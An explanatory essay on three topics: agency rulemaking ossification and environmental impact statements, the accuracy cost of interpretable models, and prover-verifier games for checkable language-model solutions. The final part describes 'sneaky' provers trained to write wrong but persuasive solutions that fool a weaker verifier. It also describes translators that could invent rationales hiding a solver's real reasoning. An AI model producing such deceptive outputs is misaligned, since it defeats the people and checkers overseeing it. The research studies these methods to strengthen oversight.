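Many legal scholars believe that hard look review has made agencies slow and timid, a claim they call the ossification thesis. McGarity set it out in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). An agency can't know which of hundreds of objections will persuade a judge, so it tries to answer them all by commissioning more studies and writing longer explanations. Because every new rule takes so much work, the agency becomes reluctant to revise old ones.

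Agencies may also turn to actions that need less explanation. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Mashaw and Harfst argued that court decisions helped push the road safety agency away from writing standards for new cars and towards recalling defective ones. Recalls are easier to defend because the agency can point to a part that failed, but Mashaw and Harfst thought they did much less for safety than standards. If they were right, court review reduced safety partly by discouraging the agency from proposing new standards.

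In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Yackee and Yackee tested the thesis statistically. They examined how many rules the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990, and how quickly, before and after courts adopted hard look review. If the thesis were right, the department should have issued fewer rules afterward or taken much longer over them. They found mixed and fairly weak evidence that ossification was a serious or widespread problem. Their earlier article, which covered many agencies, also found that extra procedures did not generally seem to prevent agencies from issuing rules.

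Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that the Interior Department was a poor place to look for delays. Most of its rules are minor, and few people would sue over the dates of a hunting season. He expected the delays to fall on the small number of rules with large economic effects, so an average over all rules would hide them.

Yackee and Yackee's results make it hard to argue that review has slowed rule-making in general. They do not show whether it has slowed the most important rules, and their method could not detect rules that officials never began. A comparison over time also cannot isolate the effect of the courts, because presidents and Congress added their own requirements in the same decades. A convincing test would compare similar major rules with and without the prospect of review, but somebody nearly always challenges major rules.

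### Environmental impact statements

Delay is easier to see in environmental review because agencies publish the dates. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as approving a motorway or a mine. The agency must describe the likely effects and the alternatives, but it does not have to choose the least harmful option.

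The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees these reviews, published figures in 2020 for 1,276 statements completed between 2010 and 2018. The average time from announcing a statement to making the decision was 4.5 years, and the median was 3.5. A quarter of the statements took less than 2.2 years, and a quarter took more than 6. In a companion survey of statements from 2013 to 2018, the final versions averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447. The council's 1978 regulations set the normal length at under 150 pages, or under 300 for unusually complex proposals.

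Only some of that time is due to documentation. While the agency writes, the developer may still be raising money, changing the design or applying for other permits, and some of that would take just as long without a statement. There is no comparison group of similar projects that went ahead without review. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny (2022), in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving NEPA Implementation*, studied about 41,000 decisions by the US Forest Service and found that a less demanding form of review did not always bring a faster decision. They attributed much of the delay to shortages of staff and money, and to waiting for information from applicants.

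Impact statements are also rare. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported estimates that fewer than 1% of the actions covered by the law need a full statement. About 95% fall into categories that agencies have already judged harmless. But the actions that need a full statement include many of the largest projects, so a small number of statements can delay a great deal of construction.

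The prospect of a lawsuit gives agencies a reason to write at length. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permits, examined appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024). Agencies won about 80% of them, but the appeals ended an average of 4.2 years after the environmental decision. An official who has seen a project wait that long may well add a hundred pages to the next environmental statement to avoid another delay, even if no decision-maker will read them. The extra length can make the statement less legible to the public it is supposed to inform.

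In 2023 Congress wrote page limits for environmental impact statements into law. A statement can now be at most 150 pages, or 300 if the proposal is extraordinarily complex, and the agency normally has two years to finish it. The limits exclude appendices, so an agency can meet them by moving material there.

### The 2025 decision

The Supreme Court addressed how closely judges read environmental impact statements in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned a proposed railway, about 88 miles long, that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, had approved it after preparing a statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court cancelled the approval, partly because it found that the Board had not sufficiently examined the effects of extra oil drilling in the basin and of refining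 the oil elsewhere.

All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that ruling. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for five of them that courts must give agencies substantial deference on what a statement covers and how much detail it contains. The Board did not have to study the effects of drilling and refining, because those were separate projects that it did not regulate. Kavanaugh blamed intrusive review by some courts for delays and ever longer statements. The other three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board had no authority to reject the railway because of what people might do with the oil.

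The decision relaxes the requirement to give reasons but does not remove it. An agency must still produce a statement, make reasonable choices about what to include, and explain those choices reasonably. The ruling applies to environmental review and leaves *State Farm* in place, so an agency that withdraws a safety rule must still discuss the obvious alternatives.

Kavanaugh added that a flaw in a statement does not by itself require a court to cancel the project, unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently without the flaw. This should give agencies less reason to write hundreds of pages as insurance. But opponents who find a real omission may also have to show what the agency would have done with the missing information, which is hard to show when the agency never collected it.

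## Restricting a predictive model to forms people can read

Banks, hospitals and courts use statistical models to predict who will repay a loan, survive an illness or commit another crime. Such a model may combine thousands of numbers in a way that nobody can follow. An organization that has to account for its predictions can try to explain the model afterwards, or it can accept only models that are simple enough to read. Three readable forms are common:

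- A rule list is a short series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a case decides it.
- A decision tree asks about one feature at a time, such as whether the patient is over 65, until it reaches a prediction.
- An additive score gives points for each feature separately and adds them up.

Every readable model is also one of the models that a developer could have chosen with no restriction. It follows that:

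lowest training error among readable models ≥ lowest training error among all models

The two sides are equal only if one of the best-fitting models is readable. But the inequality applies only to the cases used to fit the model, and a bank needs predictions about new applicants. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in the data. For example, a model that memorizes 500 past applicants makes no errors on them but has learned nothing that helps it predict the next one. A tree with three questions can't memorize 500 people, so a pattern it finds is more likely to hold for others. This advantage shrinks as the data grow, because chance patterns average out. Readable models should therefore do best on small datasets, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models are most competitive there.

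### The price of explainability

Mathematicians have worked out the performance loss from requiring a readable form most fully for clustering, which sorts items into k groups of similar ones. k-medians clustering aims to minimise the total distance from each item to the centre of its group, where distance is the sum of the differences on each feature. k-means clustering aims to minimise the total of the squared straight-line distances.

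The boundaries between the best groups usually depend on several features at once. Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, asked how much worse the groups become if they have to come from a tree with k leaves, in which each question compares one feature with a threshold. They called the ratio the price of explainability:

price = cost of the best tree clustering ÷ cost of the best unrestricted clustering

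A price of 1 means that the restricted grouping is as good as the best unrestricted one. Suppose, for example, that 20 people answer ten yes-or-no questions and an analyst wants two groups. Ten people each say yes to exactly one question, a different one for each person. The other ten each say no to exactly one question, also a different one for each person. The distance between two people is the number of answers on which they differ. The best grouping puts the mostly-no people around a centre of ten noes and the mostly-yes people around a centre of ten yeses. Everyone is one answer away from their group's centre, so the cost, which is the total distance to the centres, is 20.

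A tree with two leaves splits people on only one question. Whichever question the analyst picks, one mostly-no person answered yes and one mostly-yes person answered no, so both land in the wrong group, nine answers from its centre. The total distance is now 18 × 1 + 2 × 9 = 36, and its ratio to the original total is 36 ÷ 20 = 1.8. With 100 questions and 200 people, the ratio would be 1.98.

The better grouping in this example is easy to explain, since the question "Did you say yes more than five times?" sorts everyone correctly. But that question involves more than one feature, so the performance loss depends on which forms count as readable. *SpEx* (2025) notes that trees with richer questions can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, though such trees are arguably harder to read.

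The table gives the known bounds on the worst-case loss in performance. O(k) means that the loss grows at most in proportion to k, and Ω(k) means that it grows at least in proportion to k.

| Result | k-medians | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Moshkovitz and colleagues: never more than | O(k) | O(k²) |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues: can be at least | Ω(log k) | Ω(log k) |
| Best upper limit now | 1 + H(k−1) | O(k ln ln k) |
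| Best lower limit now | about ln k | Ω(k) |

Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved both of the newer upper limits and the newer lower limit for k-medians. With k-medians, the best tree never costs more than 1 + H(k−1) times as much as the best unrestricted clustering, where H(k−1) stands for the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k−1). This limit is 2 for two groups, about 3.8 for ten and about 6.2 for a hundred. The questionnaire nearly reaches the limit for two groups.

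Gupta and colleagues' k-medians limit comes from a procedure that starts with a good unrestricted clustering and picks thresholds at random from those that separate some of its centres, until every centre has its own leaf. A point ends up farther from its assigned centre only if a threshold cuts it off from its nearest one. Suppose the nearest centre is at distance d and the other k−1 centres all lie in different directions at a much greater distance D. The chance that a random threshold cuts off a centre from the point is proportional to the distance between them. When j distant centres remain, the chance that the next threshold cuts off the near centre is therefore about d ÷ (jD). The point would then be about D from its assigned centre, so the expected extra distance at that step is about d ÷ j. Adding the steps from j = k−1 down to 1 gives d × H(k−1), on top of the original d. Gupta and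 colleagues proved that no other arrangement of centres is worse for this procedure.

The loss from requiring a readable clustering can be much larger for k-means, because squaring the distances makes a badly misplaced point add far more to the total. The exact size of this loss is still unknown. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) extends the upper limit to objectives that raise distances to higher powers, but does not narrow the gap between the upper and lower limits for k-means.

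These limits apply to the worst possible data, and Gupta and colleagues say that practical datasets often have good trees. But they also showed that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can guarantee finding a tree within a factor of about half of ln k of the best one. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that ordinary tree-learning methods, when trained to reproduce a good clustering, can produce an arbitrarily bad one. So when a tree groups the data poorly, a better tree may exist that the method failed to find.

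### Predicting deaths from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports each model's AUC, the chance that it rates a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. On one dataset, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, which adds up a patient's features using a fixed weight for each, scored 0.77. On another, the neural networks scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression.

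A third method produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the rule to send them home would have taken away the care that was saving them.

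Accuracy tests could not have exposed this danger, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. On such a test, a model scores better if it treats asthma as protective.

The researchers could have corrected a neural network's mistake about asthma, but they had no way to know what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The researchers instead chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had made the same mistake, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They accepted an AUC 0.09 lower than the neural network's on the first dataset in order to have a model they could check.

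Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the dataset with the smaller gap, which covered 14,199 patients. They used a generalized additive model (GAM), which replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(heart rate) + …

A doctor can see from each curve how the risk changes with age or temperature. A variant called GA²M adds terms for selected pairs of features, and a doctor can read each of these terms as a heat map. The pneumonia model used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. The researchers also predicted which patients of a large hospital would be readmitted within 30 days. They compared both kinds of model with random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read.

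| Model | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA²M | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable GA²M scored highest on pneumonia and almost as high as the best model on readmission. On the pneumonia dataset, it also roughly matched the old neural networks, judging by their lead of 0.02 over logistic regression. Much of the performance loss that the hospital project accepted for legibility on that dataset was therefore due to the limits of the readable methods of the time. Caruana and colleagues did not test the dataset on which the networks had led by 0.09.

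The new model learned the asthma pattern again and also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. Nobody had noticed those two patterns in the 1990s. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana said he believed the old network had also learned the chest pain pattern. The curves also revealed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, because normal rates had been entered as zero.

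Preparing data for readable models can also reduce accuracy. For the 1990s study, doctors divided ages and laboratory results into bands, such as 40 to 54 years, so that simpler methods could use them. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA²M those bands instead of the exact measurements, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, which made it harder to read than the pneumonia model. The researchers explained individual predictions by listing the terms that mattered most for each patient. Such a list helps the doctor treating that patient, but a dangerous pattern could go unnoticed among terms that nobody has looked at.

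Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under current care. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs the repaired one.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that organizations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be as complicated as the model, so a simpler explanation must fail to match the model in some cases.

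She also denied that readable models are usually less accurate on structured data, which consist of features with a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. She wrote that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on such data once analysts have prepared the data carefully. One of her examples was a list of three rules that used only age, sex and previous offences. It predicted rearrests in a Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that may use more than 130 factors.

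Rudin expected this because limited data rarely singles out one best model. Suppose a model gets 85% of 1,000 test cases right. The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so the test can't reliably separate it from rivals that get 84% or 86%. If there are many such rivals and they differ enough from one another, at least one may be readable. She added that people who can read a model find mistakes in the data and can then build a better model, as the gap in the heart rates suggests.

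Under this reasoning, a good readable model is likely but not guaranteed, since a thousand models that perform almost equally well could all be opaque. An analyst also has to find the readable one, which can take a lot of computing. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that methods designed to produce small, sparse models took much longer to train. They call this an "interpretability tax", though it refers to training time rather than accuracy.

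### Recent comparisons on tables of data

Comparisons from the years around Rudin's article mostly supported her. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that several additive models did about as well as random forests and boosted trees on ten datasets. Since then, researchers have built tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance to make predictions from tables and need no further training on a new table.

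*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared models of both generations on four collections of classification problems. The explainable boosting machine in the table is a widely used additive model.

| Average accuracy | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
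| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

The explainable boosting machine scored within about 2 points of CatBoost on every collection and slightly higher on one, as Rudin would have expected. It scored 1.4 to 5.1 points below TabICLv2. The largest gap, on TALENT, means about 30% more errors. On 119 problems where the task was to predict a number instead of a category, its typical error was 12% larger than CatBoost's and 25% larger than TabICLv2's.

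Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 rows of each dataset for training, which probably favoured the simpler models. They were also promoting their own method, which uses TabICLv2 to find past cases similar to the new one and adjusts a simple linear rule to fit them. The method's accuracy fell between those of TabICLv2 and CatBoost. A user can read the rule but can't see why TabICLv2 chose those cases.

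Additive models may lose less accuracy than boosted trees when new cases differ from the training data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) trained models on datasets with one region removed, then tested them on that region. On 18 of the 22 datasets they compared, their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree method. The median advantage was about 0.12 in R², the share of variation a model accounts for. They had first excluded datasets on which both models failed or both did very well, so the result applies to a selected group.

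On 300 ordinary datasets, the same additive model ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at classification. But it includes a term for every pair of features. With 46 features, as in the pneumonia data, a doctor would have to read 1,035 heat maps instead of ten. The model's rankings are therefore weak evidence of how well readable models predict.

The simplest readable forms do worse on average, but their results vary widely. In *TabAbax* (2026), linear models took the last three of 41 places on BeyondArena's number-prediction problems. On its classification problems, the best linear version won 29% of its comparisons with other methods. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven datasets as F1 scores, which fall when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.70 and boosted trees 0.72. On another, logistic regression scored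 0.36, while a single decision tree reached 0.93, close to the boosted trees' 0.97. An analyst who had tried only logistic regression on the second dataset would have greatly overestimated how much performance is lost by requiring a readable model.

The best readable form for a given task is hard to predict. Billa and colleagues found that a dataset's characteristics helped predict which methods would do best at estimating numbers, but gave no useful guidance for classification. The safest course is to test several readable models alongside the best opaque one.

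### Images and language

Readable models do much worse than other models when the answer depends on combinations of many features. Suppose a case is positive if an odd number of three yes-or-no features are yes, and every combination is equally common. Knowing one or two of the features leaves the odds of a positive case at 50:50, so an additive model can only guess, even if it includes terms for pairs of features. A decision tree can solve the problem with eight leaves, but with 20 features it would need more than a million.

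In photographs and sentences, the meaning of each part depends on many others. A bright pixel may belong to a cat's ear or a car's headlight, depending on thousands of other pixels, and moving the camera changes them all. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that rule sets, trees and linear models often have modest or low accuracy on complex tasks, while deep neural networks can extract useful information from data with very many features. Nobody has written a rule list that can translate a page or describe a photograph nearly as well as a neural network.

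Rudin's argument was mainly about other kinds of decision. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) listed image classification on the internet among the low-stakes uses for which the field first developed. But Rudin included computer vision among the areas where readable models might replace opaque ones. One design she described identifies a bird by highlighting parts of the picture that resemble parts of training pictures. People can judge whether two beaks look alike, for example, though a deep network still determines what counts as similar.

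Language models have no readable substitute of this kind, so developers have trained them to write solutions that others can check, though their internal workings remain opaque.

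## Training language models to give solutions that a weaker checker can verify

A language model may solve a problem correctly but write a solution that nobody can check in a reasonable time. Developers can train it to write solutions that are easier to check, but in the best-known experiment, a model trained this way solved fewer problems than one trained for correctness alone, a loss called the legibility tax.

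The idea of a legibility tax goes back to Leike's blog post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). An alignment tax is any extra burden of making an AI system behave as people intend, and Leike separated lost performance from development costs and delays before release. The legibility tax is one kind of performance tax. Leike didn't use the phrase "legibility tax", but Kirchner and colleagues, whose team included him, cite the post for it.

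Leike preferred to measure lost performance by the extra computation needed to recover it. If a model has to attempt every problem twice and keep the better attempt to regain its earlier performance, the tax is 100%. Kirchner and colleagues measured accuracy instead, so their results do not show how much extra computation would make up the loss.

### Completeness and soundness

A solution is checkable if it meets two conditions, completeness and soundness, which Kirchner and colleagues also state formally. Let x be a problem and z a proposed solution. The function correct(x, z) equals 1 if the final answer in z is right and 0 otherwise. A prover π writes the solution π(x), and a verifier gives any solution z a score v(x, z) from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept).

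- Completeness: for every problem x, correct(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover π′ from the same family of models as π, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Kim and Lee require completeness only on problems where the prover is right. They also extend soundness to every possible wrong solution, whoever writes it.

No neural network meets either version exactly, so researchers look for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of the prover's correct solutions. The verifier should also reject most of the wrong solutions that a hostile prover can find with limited training.

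In both versions, "correct" refers only to the final answer. A solution with a mistake in an intermediate step but the right final answer counts as correct, and accepting it does not count as a verifier error.

### The order of play

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the training method in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. In their game, a verifier with limited abilities answers a yes-or-no question and earns a reward for answering correctly. A more powerful prover sends the verifier a message and earns a reward whenever the verifier answers yes, even when the correct answer is no. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no.

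Anil and colleagues proved that the result depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn to extract any information in the prover's messages, so the prover does best by sending uninformative ones. If the verifier knows the question before choosing its strategy, it can settle on the answer and ignore the prover.

The game works when the verifier first commits to a rule for checking messages, and the prover then looks for the best response to that rule on questions the verifier has not yet seen. The prover will exploit any gap in the rule, so the verifier's best choice is a rule without gaps. This outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader chooses its best strategy given that the follower will respond as well as it can. Anil and colleagues showed that, if a complete and sound rule exists, every equilibrium of this version of the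 game produces one.

A test of the game used pictures made of 10 × 10 red and blue squares, each with a small plus sign hidden in it. The verifier had to say whether the plus was blue but could look at only part of the picture. The prover saw the whole picture and learned to send the position of the blue plus. When there was no blue plus, it sent the position of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier looked there and answered no.

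The researchers then stopped training the verifier and kept training the prover to mislead it. All of the verifier's yes answers were still correct. When the researchers optimized the messages directly instead of training the prover, 99% of the yes answers were correct. They also tested a second verifier, trained with a prover that always sent truthful messages. Every yes answer it gave to an adversarial prover was wrong, because it had learned to rely on a signal that an adversarial prover could send just as easily.

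### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues extended the game from yes-or-no questions to written solutions of school mathematics problems. Both models came from the GPT-4 family. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the prover's initial training used about a thousand times as much computation as the verifier's.

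The same prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it should write incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
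2. The prover practises both roles against this verifier, which no longer changes.
3. When the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, the round ends and its solutions join the verifier's examples.

Both models go back to their starting state before each round, so only the verifier's examples carry over.

The verifier gives each solution a score V, which can be any number. For a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, its loss is:

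loss = −log σ(V of the correct solution − V of the incorrect one) + a small penalty on V²

Here σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and the penalty keeps the scores close to zero. Without the penalty, the loss is 0.69 when the two solutions score equally. It falls to 0.13 if the correct solution scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

To calculate the prover's reward, Kirchner and colleagues sample several solutions to a problem and subtract their average score from each solution's score. If the difference is zero or negative, the reward is −1 in either role. If the difference is positive, the reward is the difference when the solution suits the prover's role and the negative of the difference when it doesn't. The table applies this rule to four invented solutions to a problem whose answer is 45.

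| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 45, clearly written | 4 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Answer 36, persuasive | 3 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Answer 45, hard to follow | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Answer 75, hard to follow | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gains nothing from the third solution, although its answer is right. If the persuasive wrong solution had scored only 0.1 above the average, it would have reduced the prover's reward by 0.1, much less than the correct solution that was hard to follow did. The reward therefore favors persuading the verifier over being right, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

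Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They think the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could use style to identify which prover wrote a solution, without learning to find mistakes.

### One problem over several rounds

OpenAI's summary shows solutions to one problem at different stages of the training. Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is he?

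Before the game, the prover gave the right answer, 45, in two short lines. It wrote Shawna's age as 3², so the reader had to work out that this meant three times Aliya's age of 3. After one round, the helpful prover repeated the relevant part of the question before each calculation. By the fifth round, it simply worked out the three ages in order and explained where each number came from.

The sneaky prover's first wrong solution followed the same steps but gave 5 times 9 as 36. A verifier can learn to reject that by checking the multiplication. Once the verifier's examples included such solutions, the prover needed a different kind of error to mislead it. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 to get Shawna's age, then multiplied by 5 again and reached 75. Each multiplication was correct, so the verifier could find the mistake only by comparing the solution with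 the question.

### The accuracy given up

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover solely to reach the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, they were mostly unintelligible.

The researchers asked 75 people to judge solutions from the different provers, giving them at most 45 seconds per solution. They excluded four people who did no better than guessing, and collected almost 16,000 judgments. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from the prover trained only for correctness as when judging those from less heavily trained models. People had the most trouble with problems that the prover could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

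People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster as the rounds went on. By the end, it wrote solutions as legible as those of the original prover, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and solved many more problems. Training against the verifier, a small language model, would not necessarily make solutions clearer to people, and Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that it did.

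The helpful prover improved in accuracy only about half as much as a model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee put their final accuracies at about 60% and 80%, respectively. On those figures, the legibility tax is 20 percentage points, and the helpful prover makes twice as many errors as the other model.

This estimate may be too high. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped the correctness training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but still legible. Stopping at the right moment might have produced a prover that did as well as the helpful one without any game, though they knew of no principled way to choose that moment.

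In a pilot study, the training also made the sneaky prover's mistakes harder for people to spot as the rounds went on. But the ten judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

Kirchner and colleagues studied 2024 models on one set of fairly easy problems, all with known answers. They did not test whether a prover trained this way would write more legibly about anything else.

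### How weak the verifier should be

The game worked best when the verifier was much weaker than the prover, but not too weak. Kirchner and colleagues varied the ratio of the verifier's computation to the prover's:

| Verifier's computation relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Unstable training, with weak and illegible provers |
| About one thousandth to one sixtieth | More accurate and legible provers, and a verifier that became harder to fool |
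| Equal | Accurate but illegible provers, and a verifier that did not become harder to fool |

One prover paired with the smallest verifier filled its solution to a problem about Shawna's father with statements that it would define "useful concepts", then gave $385 as the answer. The verifier was probably too weak to tell whether a solution made sense.

An equally capable verifier can follow reasoning that people can't, so the prover has less need to write clearly. Kirchner and colleagues also suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They admit that different training settings might have helped at both extremes.

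Choosing the verifier's size therefore means choosing which reader the solutions should suit. A developer who wants people to check a model's work needs a small model that has trouble in roughly the same places as people. As provers improve, a verifier kept near human ability will fall further behind them. The experiments do not show whether the game would still work at a gap of a million to one.

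### Separating solving from explaining

In the original game, the prover has to find the answer and explain it in the same text. In 2026, Kim and Lee divided these jobs between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested.

The researchers first trained a solver only to get the right answer, then stopped training it. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's working for a smaller verifier. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it had to argue for a wrong answer, so the researchers gave it the right one to avoid. The verifier and translator trained in alternating rounds, much as before.

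When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has to keep the wrong answer. In Kim and Lee's theory, the translator still argues for that answer as persuasively as possible, and the verifier has to catch the error. Their experiment instead penalized the translator for making a wrong answer convincing. This seems better for readers, who would want the translation of a bad solution to look bad.

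They tested the system on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator (decoupled game) | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system's accuracy fell by only about 0.1 percentage points, compared with nearly 35 in the ordinary game.

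That is a much larger tax than Kirchner and colleagues found. Their helpful prover kept about half the improvement from correctness training, while Kim and Lee's version kept only about a quarter. Kim and Lee used a different training algorithm and far smaller models, with Llama-2-7b-chat (2023) as the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B (2024) as the verifier. They also stopped the ordinary game after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one, whereas the decoupled game ran for eight. Some of the 35 points may therefore be due to the game working badly with these models.

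The decoupled system also had an advantage in the comparison. Its translator started from a finished solution, while the ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee concede that this may have caused part of the tax. A fairer test would let the ordinary prover work on the problem privately before writing its proof for the verifier. If it then matched the solver's accuracy, a developer could avoid the tax without a second model, though each answer would take more computation.

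### Whether the translations are easier to check

The decoupled system would have kept its accuracy even if the translator had deleted all the working and copied only the final answer. The table's accuracy figures therefore can't show that the system avoided a legibility tax, because they don't measure legibility.

Kim and Lee did not ask people to check the translations. They observed that the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured, and published examples. One problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The trained solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and correctly answered 168.

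After eight rounds, the faithful translator wrote that 42 books went out yesterday, calculated 126 for today, and gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same two steps but gave the answer as 126. A reader who didn't know the answer would find the sneaky solution more consistent, because its last line repeats a number from its working. Before training, the translator was wordier but included the addition.

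This example shows how training can produce a tidy solution that is harder to check, because the verifier's score depends on what one small model has learned to accept. One example can't show how often this happens. Even a fairly small study with people, like the 45-second test, would show whether the translations are an improvement.

### The same answer by another route

Kim and Lee instruct the translator to follow the solver's reasoning, but its reward doesn't depend on doing so because they judge faithfulness only by the final answer. If the solver guessed 168, the translator could earn the full reward by inventing a sensible calculation that arrives at 168.

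For someone who only wants to know whether 168 is right, the invented calculation is as good as a true account, and perhaps better. Mathematicians likewise usually leave the false starts out of what they publish and present a proof that readers can check without knowing how anyone found it.

The translation is much less useful to someone deciding whether to trust the solver with the next problem. Suppose the solver advises a bank to refuse a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and a translator then writes a sound argument based on income and debts. The argument may justify the refusal, but it would hide the solver's use of the postcode.

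With a translator, developers don't have to train the solver's chain of thought to be readable. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's chain of thought to please a reader may encourage the model to hide its intentions. An investigator could still read the solver's chain of thought alongside the translation, if it were readable.

### When there is no short argument

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A translator could discard pages of failed attempts and give the reader only that equation.

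Other answers may have no short argument. Suppose a chess program judges that White can force a win within five moves. A complete proof must include an answer to every possible reply by Black. With 30 legal replies at each of the five turns, that is about 24 million lines of play. Good players can sometimes shorten the argument by ruling out whole groups of moves. The program may be right nearly every time, but a translator can't make the full proof short by writing more clearly.

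Kirchner and colleagues give face recognition as another hard case. A description of a face may fit too many people for a reader to check the identification, as with the witnesses' descriptions of the robber.

The theorems about these games do not show whether a weak checker can manage such cases. Anil and colleagues assume that a complete and sound checking rule exists, but a small model or a person in a hurry may have no such rule. Kim and Lee assume that the verifier can classify every solution perfectly, which a verifier that already knew all the answers could do without reading any proof.

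If a developer trained a translator on such problems, it would still learn to write whatever raised the verifier's score. It could then produce a convincing summary of a judgment that the reader could not check. Giving the reader the solver's record on similar problems would be more honest. The hospital did this after laboratory tests had confirmed the diagnoses of the doctor who could not explain them.

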